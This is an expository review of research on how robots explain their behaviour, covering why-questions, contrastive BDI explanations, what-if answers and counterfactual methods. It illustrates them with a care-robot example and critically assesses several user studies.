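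An earlier experiment did ask people. Zhao Han, Elizabeth Phillips and Holly Yanco published the main report on it in 2021, and *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (Han and Yanco, 2020) analysed why people wanted an explanation. In the online study, 372 people watched a video in which someone asked a Baxter, a two-armed robot, to hand over a cup. The cup was slightly out of reach, which the viewers did not know, and the robot never picked it up. It did nothing, looked at the cup, or looked at it and repeatedly moved an arm towards it. In half of the six versions, it also shook its head.

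People wanted an explanation in every version, even though the researchers had intended the movements to hint at the problem. Many took the headshake for disobedience and found the purpose of the arm movements unclear. Depending on what the robot did, they wanted to know why it had failed, why it had disobeyed, why it kept moving its arm or, if it had done nothing, what it had been doing before. Han and Yanco concluded that a robot should explain a failure rather than rely on gestures.

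All of these are requests for explanations of past actions, but people's reasons for asking often had to do with what would happen next. The most common reason, given by 98 people (26.3%), was that the robot had not done what they expected. Another 82 (22%) wanted to confirm that it would do the task, would do it correctly or was capable of it. A further 43 (11.6%) wanted to fix the robot or get help for it, and 21 (5.6%) wanted to correct their own part in the problem. The answer "I cannot reach the cup" serves most of these purposes, since it explains the failure, implies that the robot will fail again and shows that moving the cup would help.

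This experiment also suggests why Wachowiak and colleagues' participants rated why-questions so modestly. Han and Yanco's viewers had just watched a robot fail, while most of the later study's scenarios showed robots succeeding, and people have little reason to ask why when a robot neatly folds three shirts. Some of the same researchers had already examined how the situation matters in *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024), which showed 186 people 16 videos ranging from successful interactions to errors and tasks the robot could not do. Wachowiak and colleagues note that the situations in which people want explanations often involve a breakdown or surprise, such as an error, uncertainty or a poor choice of action.

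### From the dataset to a robot that answers

In *Neurosymbolic Explanation Selection in Robotics* (2026), the group used its question categories to test a system that answers questions about a robot's past behaviour. The system combines a planner, which breaks a task into steps, with a log that attaches evidence to each step, such as feedback from the navigation system or a heatmap of an image. When a user asks a question, a language model selects the relevant steps and turns their logs into an explanation.

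The test used 180 questions about six plans. The researchers scored each method by F1 (maximum 1), which combines the share of retrieved steps that are relevant with the share of relevant steps retrieved. The language model scored 0.91. A method that needs less computation and compares numerical representations of the texts scored 0.62, and a matcher based on keywords and grammar scored 0.02. People evidently do not phrase their questions in the words of a robot's plan. In a preliminary study, 30 users tended to prefer the language model's explanations to raw logs and to explanations from the planner alone.

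These results show how well the system finds the right records and which explanations users prefer to read, but not whether the explanations help anyone predict the robot. The system would suit the daughter's question about the call to the nurse but not her question about a fall, even though people rated such questions about potential issues most important.

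## A robot that gives reasons for what it did

A complete log of the morning may contain thousands of facts, and a good answer to the daughter's question has to pick out the few that led the robot to call the nurse. Picking them out is easier if the robot's program already consists of things that people would recognise as reasons. Winikoff works with programs of this kind, known as belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. A BDI agent stores what it takes to be true (its beliefs), what it is trying to achieve (its desires) and the plans it has committed to (its intentions). Programmers write the plans in advance, and the agent chooses between them as its situation changes.

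In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues base an agent's explanations on Bertram Malle's psychological work on how people explain their own behaviour. Malle identifies three kinds of reason: desires, beliefs and "valuings", which express a liking or dislike for an action or its outcome. For a BDI agent, a valuing is a preference for one option over another.

### Six reasons for fetching a card

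The algorithm works on a goal-plan tree, which breaks a goal down into smaller goals and finally into actions. Some goals require the agent to do everything below them, while others require it to choose one option. An option can have a condition that determines when it is open. An action can have preconditions, which must hold before the agent can act, and postconditions, which hold afterwards. Winikoff's example is an agent that wants coffee at a university:

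- Get coffee (choose one)
  - Kitchen coffee, if a staff card is available (in this order)
    - Get a staff card (choose one): its own, if it has one, or a colleague's, if that is available
    - Go to the kitchen
    - Get the coffee
  - Office coffee, if Ann is in her office: go there, take a pod, get the coffee
  - Shop coffee, if the agent has money: go there, pay, get the coffee

To answer "why did you do X?", the algorithm starts at X and works its way up the tree, collecting three kinds of factor.

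- Desires are the goals above X. The algorithm skips any goal that is merely a choice between options, because "I want kitchen coffee" is more informative than "I want coffee".
- Beliefs include the preconditions of X and of the actions before it, unless an earlier step brought them about. They also include the conditions on X and on the goals above it, and any failed conditions that ruled out other options.
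- Preferences come from the options that were open but that the agent did not take. The algorithm infers that the agent preferred the option it chose.

Suppose the agent fetched its own card, went to the kitchen and got coffee. It also had money, and it could have used its colleague Ann's card if she had been in. The full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six factors, but only two of them are needed to answer "why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?"

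| Factor | Kind | With the foil "a colleague's card" |
|---|---|---|
| I want kitchen coffee | Desire | Dropped |
| I have my own card | Belief | Kept |
| A staff card is available | Belief | Dropped |
| Ann is not in her office | Belief | Dropped |
| I prefer my own card to a colleague's | Preference | Kept |
| I prefer kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Preference | Dropped |

### The foil as a filter

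The algorithm filters the full answer by applying stricter rules to each kind of factor. A goal N above the action X now counts only if it is not also above the foil F (ancest(N, X) ∧ ¬ancest(N, F)). Wanting kitchen coffee is a reason to get either card, so it cannot explain the choice between them. The algorithm also ignores every choice the agent made before the paths to X and F diverged, which removes Ann and the shop from the answer.

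The explanation also leaves out the preconditions of earlier actions. Winikoff justifies this with the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation, under which people say what is relevant. Someone who asks about an action presumably found nothing odd in what came before it, or they would have asked about that instead.

When options are ordered, the agent takes the first one whose condition holds. The care robot's five-line policy works this way. A full explanation of its call at 8:25 would include why each earlier line did not apply: the woman had not fallen, a dose was due and she had not responded, and the robot had no reminders left. The foil "remind again" belongs to line 3, so the algorithm drops the factors from lines 1 and 2, leaving the two used reminders and the 15 minutes since the second.

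The filter is less selective than the card example suggests. If someone asks the coffee agent why it got its own card instead of going to Ann's office, Winikoff's definition returns all six factors. The paths to the card and to the office split at the top of the tree, so the algorithm filters out nothing. The answer even includes the preference for kitchen coffee over shop coffee, although the question wasn't about the shop, because the algorithm reports on every option the agent passed over where the paths split, not only the one that contains the foil.

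### When nobody names the foil

People often leave the foil unsaid. Winikoff's solution is to find every valid foil, work out the answer for each and combine them:

E(X/?) = ⋃ E(X/f), over all valid foils f

The agent leaves out a factor only if every possible foil would remove it. This caution keeps the agent from omitting the one reason the person wanted, but it can undo the benefit of the filter. For example, getting its own card has three valid foils: getting a colleague's card, going to Ann's office and going to the shop. The foil of going to Ann's office is enough to bring back all six factors, so when the contrast is unspoken, the answer is as long as the full explanation.

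The definition of a valid foil is also narrower than what people might have in mind. The action and the foil must lie under a common choice, and each must be a possible first step of its own option. Going to the kitchen has no valid foil because it is the second step towards getting coffee there, after getting a card. A person who first notices the agent when it sets off for the kitchen may still wonder why it isn't going to the shop, but she would have to name the shop herself.

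In *Ex-Plan*, Davies and Esfandiari describe a related method in which the user must always name the foil. Their example is a household robot that orders beer online instead of taking one from the fridge. By their account, Winikoff's method would start with four factors: the robot wants its owner to have a beer, it is at the fridge, it has no beer in hand, and there is no beer in the fridge. Naming the foil "get a beer from the fridge" leaves only the last factor. Ex-Plan finds the same missing condition, beer in the fridge, by comparing the plan the robot followed with the most similar plan that contains the foil. It then searches the log for when the robot stopped believing there was beer in the fridge.

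That extra step would help the daughter by backing up the reason "I had used both reminders" with a detail she can check, "I gave the second reminder at 8:10." But Ex-Plan works best when something blocked the foil. If both options were open, as with the two staff cards, it needs a record from the agent's software of why it selected one. Winikoff's preferences supply that reason.

### A thousand random trees

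A filter can only shorten an explanation or leave it unchanged. To measure how much it removes, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees, each with at least 20 nodes, at most five levels, and two to five branches below each goal. These settings imitate a 22-node tree from an earlier study of explainable agents. For every action in every tree, the program made up a history in which the agent performed that action, then compared the size of the full explanation with that of the contrastive explanation for each valid foil.

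The median contrastive explanation stopped growing once the full explanation had more than about ten factors, and it stayed roughly the same size for full explanations of up to about 25 factors. This fits how the filter works, since a long history adds many preconditions from earlier actions and the filter removes all of them. Two trees that Winikoff did not generate, an elevator controller and a delivery system, also gave much shorter contrastive explanations.

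The test counts factors in trees with arbitrary conditions, so it is good evidence that the method works on large programs. It cannot show whether the remaining factors are the ones a person needs.

### Pancakes and a rescue drone

Winikoff ran an online experiment. Of the 161 people who responded, 30 failed at least one attention check, such as by agreeing that autonomous systems should be made out of cheese. Another 27 rated their trust inconsistently, which left 104 for analysis. Removing people because of their trust ratings is a little risky in a study of trust, since a confusing explanation could make someone's ratings inconsistent.

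Participants read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone, each describing the situation and what the system did. Winikoff randomly assigned each person to receive a full explanation, a contrastive explanation or none. The averages in the paper imply that 35, 34 and 35 people remained in these groups, respectively. In the second robot scenario, the robot has no mixer and mixes the ingredients by hand. The full explanation is that it wants to make pancake mix, wants to make pancakes and does not have a mixer. The contrastive explanation is only that it does not have a mixer.

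After three scenarios, participants rated their trust in the system from 1 to 5 on several statements, including whether it was predictable, whether they could count on it and whether they were wary of it. People who received contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than people who received full ones (p = 0.009 for the robot and 0.042 for the drone). Winikoff's paper gives the medians for full explanations in two inconsistent orders, and the final conference version, published in May 2026, still contains the discrepancy.

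| Median trust (1 to 5) | Contrastive | None | Full, when compared with contrastive | Full, when compared with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.33 | 3.0 | 3.17 |
| Rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.5 | 3.17 | 3.0 |

Two of the numbers in one of the comparisons are probably swapped, but the ranking is the same either way. Trust was highest with contrastive explanations, lower with no explanation and lowest with full explanations. Winikoff had predicted that both kinds of explanation would raise trust, but neither differed significantly from no explanation. The median for contrastive explanations was only 0.17 above the median for none.

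Participants also judged whether the system had done what it should, answering yes, no or unsure. In two scenarios, the pancake flip and the drone's trip to a charging station, people given a full explanation were significantly less likely to answer yes than people given none (p = 0.010 and 0.012). Contrastive explanations did not have this effect. They did better than full explanations in the first two pancake scenarios, and in one they also gave people a stronger sense of understanding the robot's decision.

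People's general trust in technology, which Winikoff measured before the scenarios, correlated with their trust in the robot (0.52) and in the drone (0.38). So their trust in the two machines depended noticeably on attitudes they already had.

The choice of scenarios may explain why explanations had so little effect. Every participant, including those in the group without explanations, had already read most of the relevant facts. If they had just read that a robot has no mixer, they knew why it was mixing by hand. The daughter doesn't know that her mother missed two reminders, so the same kind of explanation could help her much more. The systems also behaved sensibly in every scenario, so more trust was a good result, but the experiment did not test whether a short reason would also raise trust in a robot that had made a bad decision.

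### Too long, or about the wrong thing?

Winikoff suggests that the full explanations did badly because they were too long or too complex, and cites an earlier study of a health app for children with diabetes, in which users followed the app's recommendations less when it explained them. The researchers in that study suspected instead that the explanations told people what they already knew.

Several results count against length as the main reason two of the full explanations lowered belief in the system's correctness. Participants rated whether their explanation had too little detail, too much or about the right amount, and these ratings did not differ significantly between the full and contrastive groups. The two explanations that lowered belief were fairly short, with four clauses each. The longest ones, in the drone's last two scenarios, had six or seven clauses and showed no such effect.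 With about 35 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect, but if length were the main problem, the longest explanations should have lowered belief the most.

Earlier work also gives little evidence that people prefer short explanations. Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, asked people to imagine a phone assistant that unexpectedly bought them a bus ticket, then had them rank five explanations. People ranked the explanation that combined beliefs and preferences highest, above a shorter one with only preferences and a longer one that contained everything. Including preferences made the odds that people would prefer an explanation about 11 times as high. The explanations in the pancake and drone experiment contained only beliefs and desires, so they left out preferences, the element that had mattered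 most to people in the earlier work.

Some of the full explanations were also odd. The robot gives "I want to cook pancakes" and "I want to make pancakes" as separate reasons for flipping a pancake. In two scenarios, the drone has agreed to deliver supplies, but its full explanation cites "a task to guide the first responder". The contrastive versions omit these clauses. Some of the extra trust in the contrastive versions may come from the filter removing awkward or apparently mistaken statements. A better writer could have fixed those statements without making the explanation contrastive.

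Winikoff's other proposed reason is that the foil may not have matched the question people had in mind. At the end of the survey, all participants compared both explanations for each scenario. They preferred the contrastive one in the first two scenarios and the full one in the next two, with no significant preference in the last two. In the third scenario, the foil was flipping the pancake by tossing it, so the contrastive explanation was "I did this because I have a spatula". Anyone who wondered why the robot was flipping the pancake at that moment needed to hear that the first side was ready, but the filter had removed that information.

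The fourth scenario seems to have the same problem. A drone that has agreed to guide a rescuer flies towards a charging station because its battery is low. The contrastive explanation uses charging immediately as the foil, so it mentions only that the drone had not yet reached the station. Most people would want to know why the drone left the rescuer, not why it didn't charge immediately, but only the full explanation mentions the low battery.

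A mismatched foil therefore explains people's preferences fairly well, but not their ratings of correctness. In these same two scenarios, people who saw both explanations preferred the full one, but people who received only the full one doubted the system more than people who received no explanation. So asking users which explanation they like is a poor way to find out which one will make them trust a system. Letting the user name the foil, as Winikoff recommends, would at least address the mismatch. Winikoff also cites a driving study in which contrastive explanations helped people assign responsibility for accidents but did not improve their understanding.

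### A cookie from a stranger

In *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026) studied behaviour that, unlike anything in the pancake scenarios, gives people a reason to be suspicious. They asked Americans to imagine that a person or a small humanoid robot approached them on a walk, said it had cookies left over from eating with friends, and offered them one. In half of the versions, the person or robot also offered to pay them two dollars to eat it. Earlier experiments had found that such generosity makes people imagine "phantom costs" (hidden risks or bad intentions). The researchers recruited 321 people and analysed the answers of 292, after excluding some for reasons such as dietary restrictions.

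People rated the story's plausibility at 5.45 out of 7 when a human told it and 2.75 when a robot did. The more plausible they found it, the less they suspected bad intentions, the more they trusted the speaker and the more likely they were to accept the cookie. The link between plausibility and suspicion was stronger for the robot than for the human.

These results fit the idea that a good reason can reduce suspicion, but they don't establish it. Lebrun and colleagues told everyone the same story and compared people who found it more or less believable, rather than giving some people a plausible reason and others an implausible one. Someone who already trusts robots may be more willing to believe almost anything a robot tells her. Participants also rated plausibility after they had decided about the cookie and judged the speaker's intentions, so some may have adjusted their view of the story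 to match. The researchers recommend varying plausibility directly in future experiments.

Treating the extra trust as a success is also a problem, because the robot's story was false. Robots do not eat cookies, yet the people who found the story plausible trusted the robot more, which is the opposite of calibrated trust. A BDI agent's reasons have an advantage here because they come from the structure that produced the action. But a true reason can also sound strange, and Lebrun and colleagues' findings suggest that people may judge the robot less favorably when it does.

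### Two robots and a board game

*Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction* (Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues, 2022) reports an older test with a measure closer to behaviour. In early 2021, 92 people watched online videos of two simulated humanoid robots playing Ultimate Tic-Tac-Toe, a harder version of tic-tac-toe with nine small boards inside a large one. In two of the three groups, one robot explained its moves while the other only announced them. In the third group, neither explained its moves. Participants watched clips from three games, with three moves by each robot in every clip, and bet on the winner of each game.

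People rated the explaining robots as more lively and human-like, but not as more intelligent, likeable, safe or competent. The explaining robots did not attract more bets either, receiving 90 of 183 (49%) across the two groups that had one. Ambsdorf and colleagues acknowledge that the extra liveliness is unsurprising, since the explaining robot also talked more.

The lack of effect on perceived competence, which they describe as surprising, was arguably the right outcome. Both robots used the same learned program to choose their moves, so neither deserved more confidence. Explanations that attracted bets would have misled people. The colour of the robots may have misled them anyway. In the group without explanations, the red robot received 57 of 93 bets, although the blue one behaved in the same way.

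The explanations also did not give the robots' actual reasons. A neural network chose each move, and a separate program then looked for a justification among 12 human-written rules. "I have blocked my opponent here" might correctly describe what a move achieved, but it did not show that the network chose the move for that reason. Arnold and colleagues would call this a rationalisation. A goal-plan tree avoids the problem, but only for robots that people have programmed with explicit goals and plans. Winikoff suggests that researchers might extend the method to other agents by modelling their observed behaviour and ascribing beliefs and intentions to them. That would bring back some of the risk, because the ascribed reasons might not be the ones that produced the behaviour.

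### If Ann had been in

None of these experiments tested what-if answers. Winikoff's participants rated how predictable the systems were but never had to predict anything. The bets in the board-game study were on who would win, not on what a robot would do next. Winikoff leaves both what-if questions and questions about what would have to change for the agent to behave differently to future work.

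The coffee agent could not do this just by rephrasing its reasons. Its algorithm lists the failed condition of any unavailable option, whether or not the agent would have chosen that option had it been available. Because "Ann is not in her office" is one of the six factors, a listener could easily, and perhaps wrongly, conclude that the agent would have gone to Ann if she had been in. Its choice would then have depended on whether it prefers her coffee to the kitchen's, and the six factors do not include that preference because the agent never had to act on it. To answer "what would you do if Ann were in?", the agent would have to change only its belief about Ann, look up the missing preference and make the choice again.

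## Robots that work out what they would do

A robot in a flat has more to do than Winikoff's coffee agent, because the person asking uses everyday words and leaves out most of the situation. Suppose the daughter asks the care robot about her mother, "What would you do if she went out for an early walk?" The robot represents its situation with five facts, and whether the mother is at home is not one of them.

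### Five steps from a question to an answer

1. Turn the words into a situation. The closest match to "went out" is that she has not fallen and does not respond.
2. Fill in what the daughter left out. The robot assumes that her mother leaves before 8:00 without taking her medicine, and that she stays out for an hour.
3. Run the policy. At 8:00 a dose is due and there have been no reminders, so line 3 applies and the robot reminds her.
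4. Predict the consequences, and run the policy again on each new situation. Nobody responds, so the robot gives a second reminder at 8:10 and calls the nurse at 8:25.
5. Put the result into words: "I would remind her twice, then call the nurse at 8:25."

A robot that stopped after the third step would answer, "I would remind her." That answer is true, but it doesn't warn the daughter that a walk will lead to a nurse visiting an empty flat. Other household questions also depend on the fourth step. For example, the answer to the question about dropped clothing, from the survey by Wachowiak and colleagues, depends on whether the robot would notice the clothing, which depends on where it lands.

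Each step can fail. In the first step, the robot might reason that a woman who is out walking must be up and well, translate this as "she has responded", and answer that it would wait. In the second step, it would give the same wrong answer if it assumed that she had already taken her medicine. It could avoid the second mistake by stating its assumption or asking whether she had taken it.

The situation a user describes may also be impossible. In *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, Brandão, Canal and colleagues built a planner that handles a similar problem in contrastive questions. The user draws the movement she expected the robot to make. If that movement would cause a collision, the planner finds the nearest one that works and asks whether she meant that instead.

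Their work also shows how the third step can fail. A second planner had ten seconds to find a way for a robot to reach a shelf. With 30 seconds, it would have found the route the user expected. A robot that has more time to work out a what-if answer than it has to plan its actions may therefore describe something it wouldn't actually do.

The fourth step requires a model of the woman as well as the robot, since she might come home at 8:15 and respond. In the fifth step, a shorter answer such as "I would call for help" could make the daughter think the robot would call an ambulance.

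### A simulator inside the robot

Winfield and Blackmore (2021), in *Experiments in Artificial Culture*, describe robots that carry out the middle steps all the time. Each robot contains a simulator, which they call a consequence engine, with models of the robot and its surroundings and an exact copy of the robot's controller. A tracking system keeps the model of the surroundings up to date with the objects, people and other robots nearby.

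The engine typically generates 30 actions that the robot could take next and simulates ten seconds of each one. It then evaluates the outcomes, and the robot uses the results to choose what to do. The cycle repeats every half second, so the engine simulates 300 seconds of activity in that time, or 600 times faster than real time. In one set of experiments, robots with this engine acted to protect another robot, which stood in for a person, from harm.

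The engine works out what would happen if the robot took a certain action, but the daughter wants to know what action the robot would take if something happened. To answer her, the robot would have to replace the tracking system's picture of the present with the situation she describes, simulate its possible actions and report the one it would choose. Most of the components for this already exist, but ten seconds is too short for many of her questions. It might be enough for the robot's first reaction to a fall, but not for 25 minutes of unanswered reminders.

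Winfield and Blackmore propose that a robot could also speak its simulations aloud, as in "If I turned left, I would collide with the wall." A second robot would hear the sentence, turn it back into an action, and run that action in its own simulator. They welcome some errors in speech and hearing because they want to study how stories change as robots retell them, but a person relying on the robot's answer would not want those errors.

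The same simulations could help answer why-questions. A basic robot of this kind erases its results after every cycle. Winfield and Blackmore suggest adding a long-term memory, because the simulation that led to an action is, in effect, the reason for it. Contrastive questions depend on the simulations of rejected actions, which they consider less useful to store. If someone asks why the robot didn't turn left, the answer is in the simulation where it turned left and hit the wall.

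### Summarising a whole controller

With a simulator, a robot answers one question at a time. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presents a way for robots to summarise their policies for the people they work with.

Their system needs a vocabulary of yes-or-no descriptions, such as "a dose is due" or "she has fallen", and a record of what the controller does in many states. To answer "when do you call the nurse?", it collects all the states in which the robot calls, then looks for a short combination of descriptions that fits those states and no others. The care robot would answer, "When she has fallen, or when a dose is due, she has not responded, and 15 minutes have passed since my second reminder."

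To answer "what do you do when...?", the system finds the states that fit the user's description and summarises the actions the robot takes in them. The answer will be vague if the question is too vague. For example, if the daughter asks what the robot does when a dose is due, it can only say that it reminds her mother, waits or calls the nurse, depending on the circumstances.

The first kind of answer has a clear advantage over a single what-if answer, because the daughter can learn that the robot would call after a fall without having to think of a fall herself. But if the record doesn't include falls, the summary will leave them out and still sound complete. The robot's vocabulary also limits the summary, since a robot with no description for "out of the flat" cannot mention it.

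Hayes and Shah applied the method to controllers with hand-written rules, to controllers that had learned a table of values by trial and error, and to neural networks. The method therefore does not require the explicit goals and plans that Winikoff's method depends on.

### One model for both kinds of answer

In 2024, Love, Andriella and Alenyà, in *What Would I Do If...?*, described a robot that stands in a public place and tries to start conversations. For each person it sees, it calculates how confident it is that it has detected their pose correctly, and how engaged they seem to be, given their distance and whether they are looking at it. It multiplies the two numbers to get a score:

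Score(X) = confidence(X) × engagement(X)

The robot greets the person with the highest score if that score is above a threshold. If it sees people but none scores above the threshold, it makes a general greeting. If it sees no one, it does nothing.

The explanations come from a causal model, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. Distance and gaze affect engagement, and engagement and confidence affect the decision. When the software changes one variable, it recalculates the variables it affects, directly or indirectly, and leaves the others unchanged.

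This example uses invented numbers. Suppose engagement is gaze × (1 − distance/10), with distance in metres, and the threshold is 0.4. Two people are looking straight at the robot, so each has a gaze value of 1.

| Person | Distance | Engagement | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 m | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| B | 4 m | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |

The robot greets A. To explain why, the software repeatedly moves A further away in the model and recalculates the decision. A's score drops below B's when 0.9 × (1 − distance/10) is less than 0.48, which happens beyond about 4.7 metres. The robot can then say, "I greeted A because A was less than 4.7 metres away. If A had been further away, I would have greeted B."

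Now a visitor asks, "What would you do if someone else stood a metre away and looked at you?" The software adds a person C with an engagement of 0.9. C's score is this engagement times the robot's confidence, which the visitor hasn't specified, so it exceeds A's 0.72 only if the confidence is above 0.8. If C is in plain view and the confidence is 0.95, C scores 0.855 and the robot greets C. If C is half hidden by a pillar and the confidence is 0.6, C scores 0.54 and the robot still greets A. A good answer would be "I would greet them if I could see them clearly."

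Love and colleagues' robot explained its own decisions, and the software chose what to vary. It did not take questions like the visitor's, but the calculation is the same in both cases, so one model could do both.

### Explaining a whole task

In *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025) extend the method from single decisions, such as a greeting, to robots that follow a behaviour tree, a common type of control program that works through a branching set of conditions and actions in order. Their software builds most of the causal model from the tree, and designers supply the rest, including how facts about the surroundings affect one another.

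Their main example is a simulated robot that runs memory exercises, in which it shows the user a sequence to repeat. A carer might ask why the robot ended the task instead of showing the sequence again. The robot could answer that the user's frustration was 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that it would have shown the sequence again if the frustration had been 0.7 or lower.

To find such an answer, the software restores the moment from the robot's memory, changes one variable at a time and checks whether the robot would have taken the other action. If no single change is enough, it tries combinations. In the memory exercise, it tried an average of 316 changes per question and took about half a second. Each check answers a small what-if question using the software's own model. To answer a user's what-if question, the software would need to test only the change she names.

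To test the method, the researchers changed one fact at the start of a run, checked whether the robot behaved differently and, if so, had the software explain the difference. The robot's behaviour changed in 687 of 1,800 cases with randomly generated trees and in 196 of 200 cases in the memory exercise. The software's explanations included the changed fact every time.

This perfect score shows that the search works, but not that the answers would be right in a home. The researchers gave the software a model of the user that matched the simulation's rules, and they controlled the random noise. Nobody can supply such a model of a real person. The software also returned about ten explanations per question in the memory exercise, and up to 37, so it could include the right one without singling it out.

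Two language models given the same information named the changed fact in only 6% to 53% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. The researchers ran these small models on their own computer, so the result is weak evidence of what the best models of 2026 could do.

Love and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on what designers know. If the designers leave an arrow out of the model, the software can't find explanations that depend on it. The omission would also make what-if answers wrong. For example, if the care robot's model had no arrow from the television's volume to whether the robot hears a reply, the robot would say it would wait after any reply, however loud the television was.

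The group has since put a version of the method on a real home robot. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) uses it to explain one of the robot's skills, asking people for help, while four other programs explain the rest. A selector decides which program should answer each question. *Causal Explanations for Robot Decisions and Beliefs* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2026) reports that the selector chose correctly in 99.4% of cases. This accuracy is less impressive because a fixed rule chooses the program whenever a skill or plan has failed, and a language model interprets the question only when nothing has failed. Choosing a program is also easier than turning a question into a situation. The group lists translating everyday questions into formal ones and handling uncertainty as future work.

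### Policies that nobody wrote

All of these methods are easier to use when the robot's situation is described by a list of facts. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and produces movements. To ask it about a fall, the question must first be turned into images of a fall.

They might come from a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what will happen next, often as images. Cannizzaro (2025), in a doctoral thesis at Oxford, combines generative world models with causal models and planning under uncertainty, and applies the combination to robots' decisions and explanations. But a world model trained on few falls may generate unrealistic ones. The policy would then react to something that would never appear in the flat, and the robot would report that reaction as its answer.

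Another approach is to train the policy to describe its own actions. *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution* (2025) uses one model to generate both a robot's actions and descriptions of them. The descriptions are meant to tell people what the robot is doing and how, so that they can infer why. However, a description of the current action doesn't answer a what-if question, and it can fail to match the action. Researchers also worry about this kind of mismatch in language models that predict their own behaviour.

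### Creating the situation to check the answer

The daughter can test the care robot's claim that it would call the nurse after a fall by warning the nurse, lying down on the living room floor and seeing whether the robot calls. She can't test "if she had replied, I would not have called" this way, because nobody can repeat that morning.

A staged test checks more than the robot's own calculation does. When the robot runs its policy on "she has fallen", it assumes that it would notice the fall. A robot that learned to recognise falls in bright rooms may not recognise one in a dark hallway, even if its policy for responding to falls is perfect. The daughter would find this out by lying down in the hallway with the lights off. A test can also expose an inaccurate simulator, such as one that shows the robot rolling over a rug that actually stops it.

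One test is not enough if chance affects the outcome. Winfield and Blackmore programmed two robots with consequence engines to approach and pass each other safely. Four times out of five they passed smoothly, but one time in five both turned the same way and kept sidestepping into each other's path, as people sometimes do in corridors. If a robot had predicted a smooth pass, three tests in a row would all have matched the prediction 51% of the time (0.8³), and ten in a row would have done so 11% of the time. "We would probably pass smoothly" would have been a better answer, and Love and colleagues hope to build robots that can express this kind of uncertainty.

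Answers can also go out of date. If the maker retrains the robot in March, what it said in February may no longer be true, even if nobody in the flat has noticed a change. The maker could keep a list of the questions a household has asked, run them again after each update and report any answers that have changed. This would be especially useful for questions about situations that people cannot safely stage, such as a fire.

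### What users have gained so far

Love and colleagues tested their greeting robot in the entrance hall of a university building, where it stood for eight hours a day over four days. They analysed the results of 92 people who approached it for the first time. Each person saw a picture of the robot's latest decision. Thirty people read only a description of the decision, 31 also read a reason, and the other 31 read a reason and a counterfactual statement.

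The researchers then asked the participants to imagine that someone called Bob was also there, and to predict what the robot would do if, for example, he was not looking at it. A correct answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −1. The average score was 0.06 with only a description, 0.23 with a reason, and 0.03 with a reason and a counterfactual statement.

Love and colleagues report that reasons significantly improved people's predictions and that the counterfactual statements cancelled the benefit. The averages support neither conclusion well. The largest difference between two groups is 0.20, while individual scores had a standard deviation of about 0.9. With about 30 people in each group, the standard error of that difference is about 0.23, so it could easily arise by chance. The regression results are much stronger than these averages suggest, and the paper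 does not explain why.

If counterfactual statements do hinder listeners, the researchers suggest that the extra sentence may be too much to take in or may mislead. In *Fostering human-robot mutual understanding by explaining the internal beliefs*, Love gives the example of a robot that says it approached Person A because Person C was not very interested, and that it would otherwise have approached C. A listener could conclude that the robot had wanted to talk to C all along.

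The experiment did not measure trust or let people ask the robot their own what-if questions. Winfield and Blackmore did not test their proposal with people, and Hayes and Shah demonstrated their method on controllers but did not measure users' trust. So none of the three projects provides evidence that what-if answers change how much people trust a robot.

The closest evidence is about other kinds of explanation. In a study of 100 people, Chen, Boggess and Feng (*Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, 2020) found that contrastive explanations of a robot's plans increased understanding and trust. Love and colleagues cite a study in which people found a language model's explanations of a behaviour tree less understandable and less trustworthy than explanations from fixed templates. If the same is true of what-if answers, their wording could affect trust even when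 the calculation behind them is correct.

*Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people understand a classifier, rather than a robot, better when they can control how its counterfactuals are generated. Some of the 64 non-experts could choose which features the software should emphasise or leave out. They understood the classifier no better than those without this control, and they reported the most mental demand and frustration. These participants were adjusting settings, whereas the daughter would be asking about situations that worried her, so the result may not apply to her.

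## Why, why not, how to and what if: comparisons in context-aware systems

In an early experiment, Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) compared answers to different questions about one system and asked people about trust. Their paper, *Why and why not explanations improve the intelligibility of context-aware intelligent systems*, is about systems that sense their surroundings and act without waiting for a command. A phone that silences itself in a library is a simple example, and the care robot is a more elaborate one.

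The researchers showed more than 200 people examples of a system's operation and automatically generated explanations, then tested how well the participants understood the system. The explanations answered why, why-not, how-to and what-if questions. A why-not answer explains why the system didn't do something else, and a how-to answer states the conditions that would produce a particular result.

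People who received why-answers understood the system better and reported stronger feelings of trust. Those who received why-not answers understood it less well but still performed adequately. The paper's title describes both kinds of answer as an improvement, so "less well" is presumably relative to why-answers, not to no explanation.

Lim and colleagues mention no benefit from how-to or what-if answers in their title or abstract, so these headline results don't establish whether what-if answers raised trust, lowered it or left it unchanged. However, according to *Generation of Counterfactual Explanations in Smart Environments* (Trapp, 2024), they speculated that how-to and what-if answers might be more useful than why-answers for systems that act on their own initiative.

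### Why simple systems favour why-answers

Such a comparison can favour why-answers, as a hypothetical device shows. The device takes three whole-number readings, each from 1 to 10, and lights a lamp if the first is above 5 and the second is above 3. A listener given the why-answer "because the first reading is above 5 and the second is above 3" can predict that the lamp is on for 350 of the 1,000 possible combinations of readings. A listener who also assumes that there are no other rules can predict that it is off for the remaining 650.

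Each what-if answer covers only one combination of readings. A user could find each threshold in at most four questions by halving the range each time, so eight would be enough for both. But she would already need to know which readings mattered and that the rule used thresholds. If the experimenter chose the questions for her, each answer would only be another example of the system's operation, and people in the 2009 study were already seeing examples.

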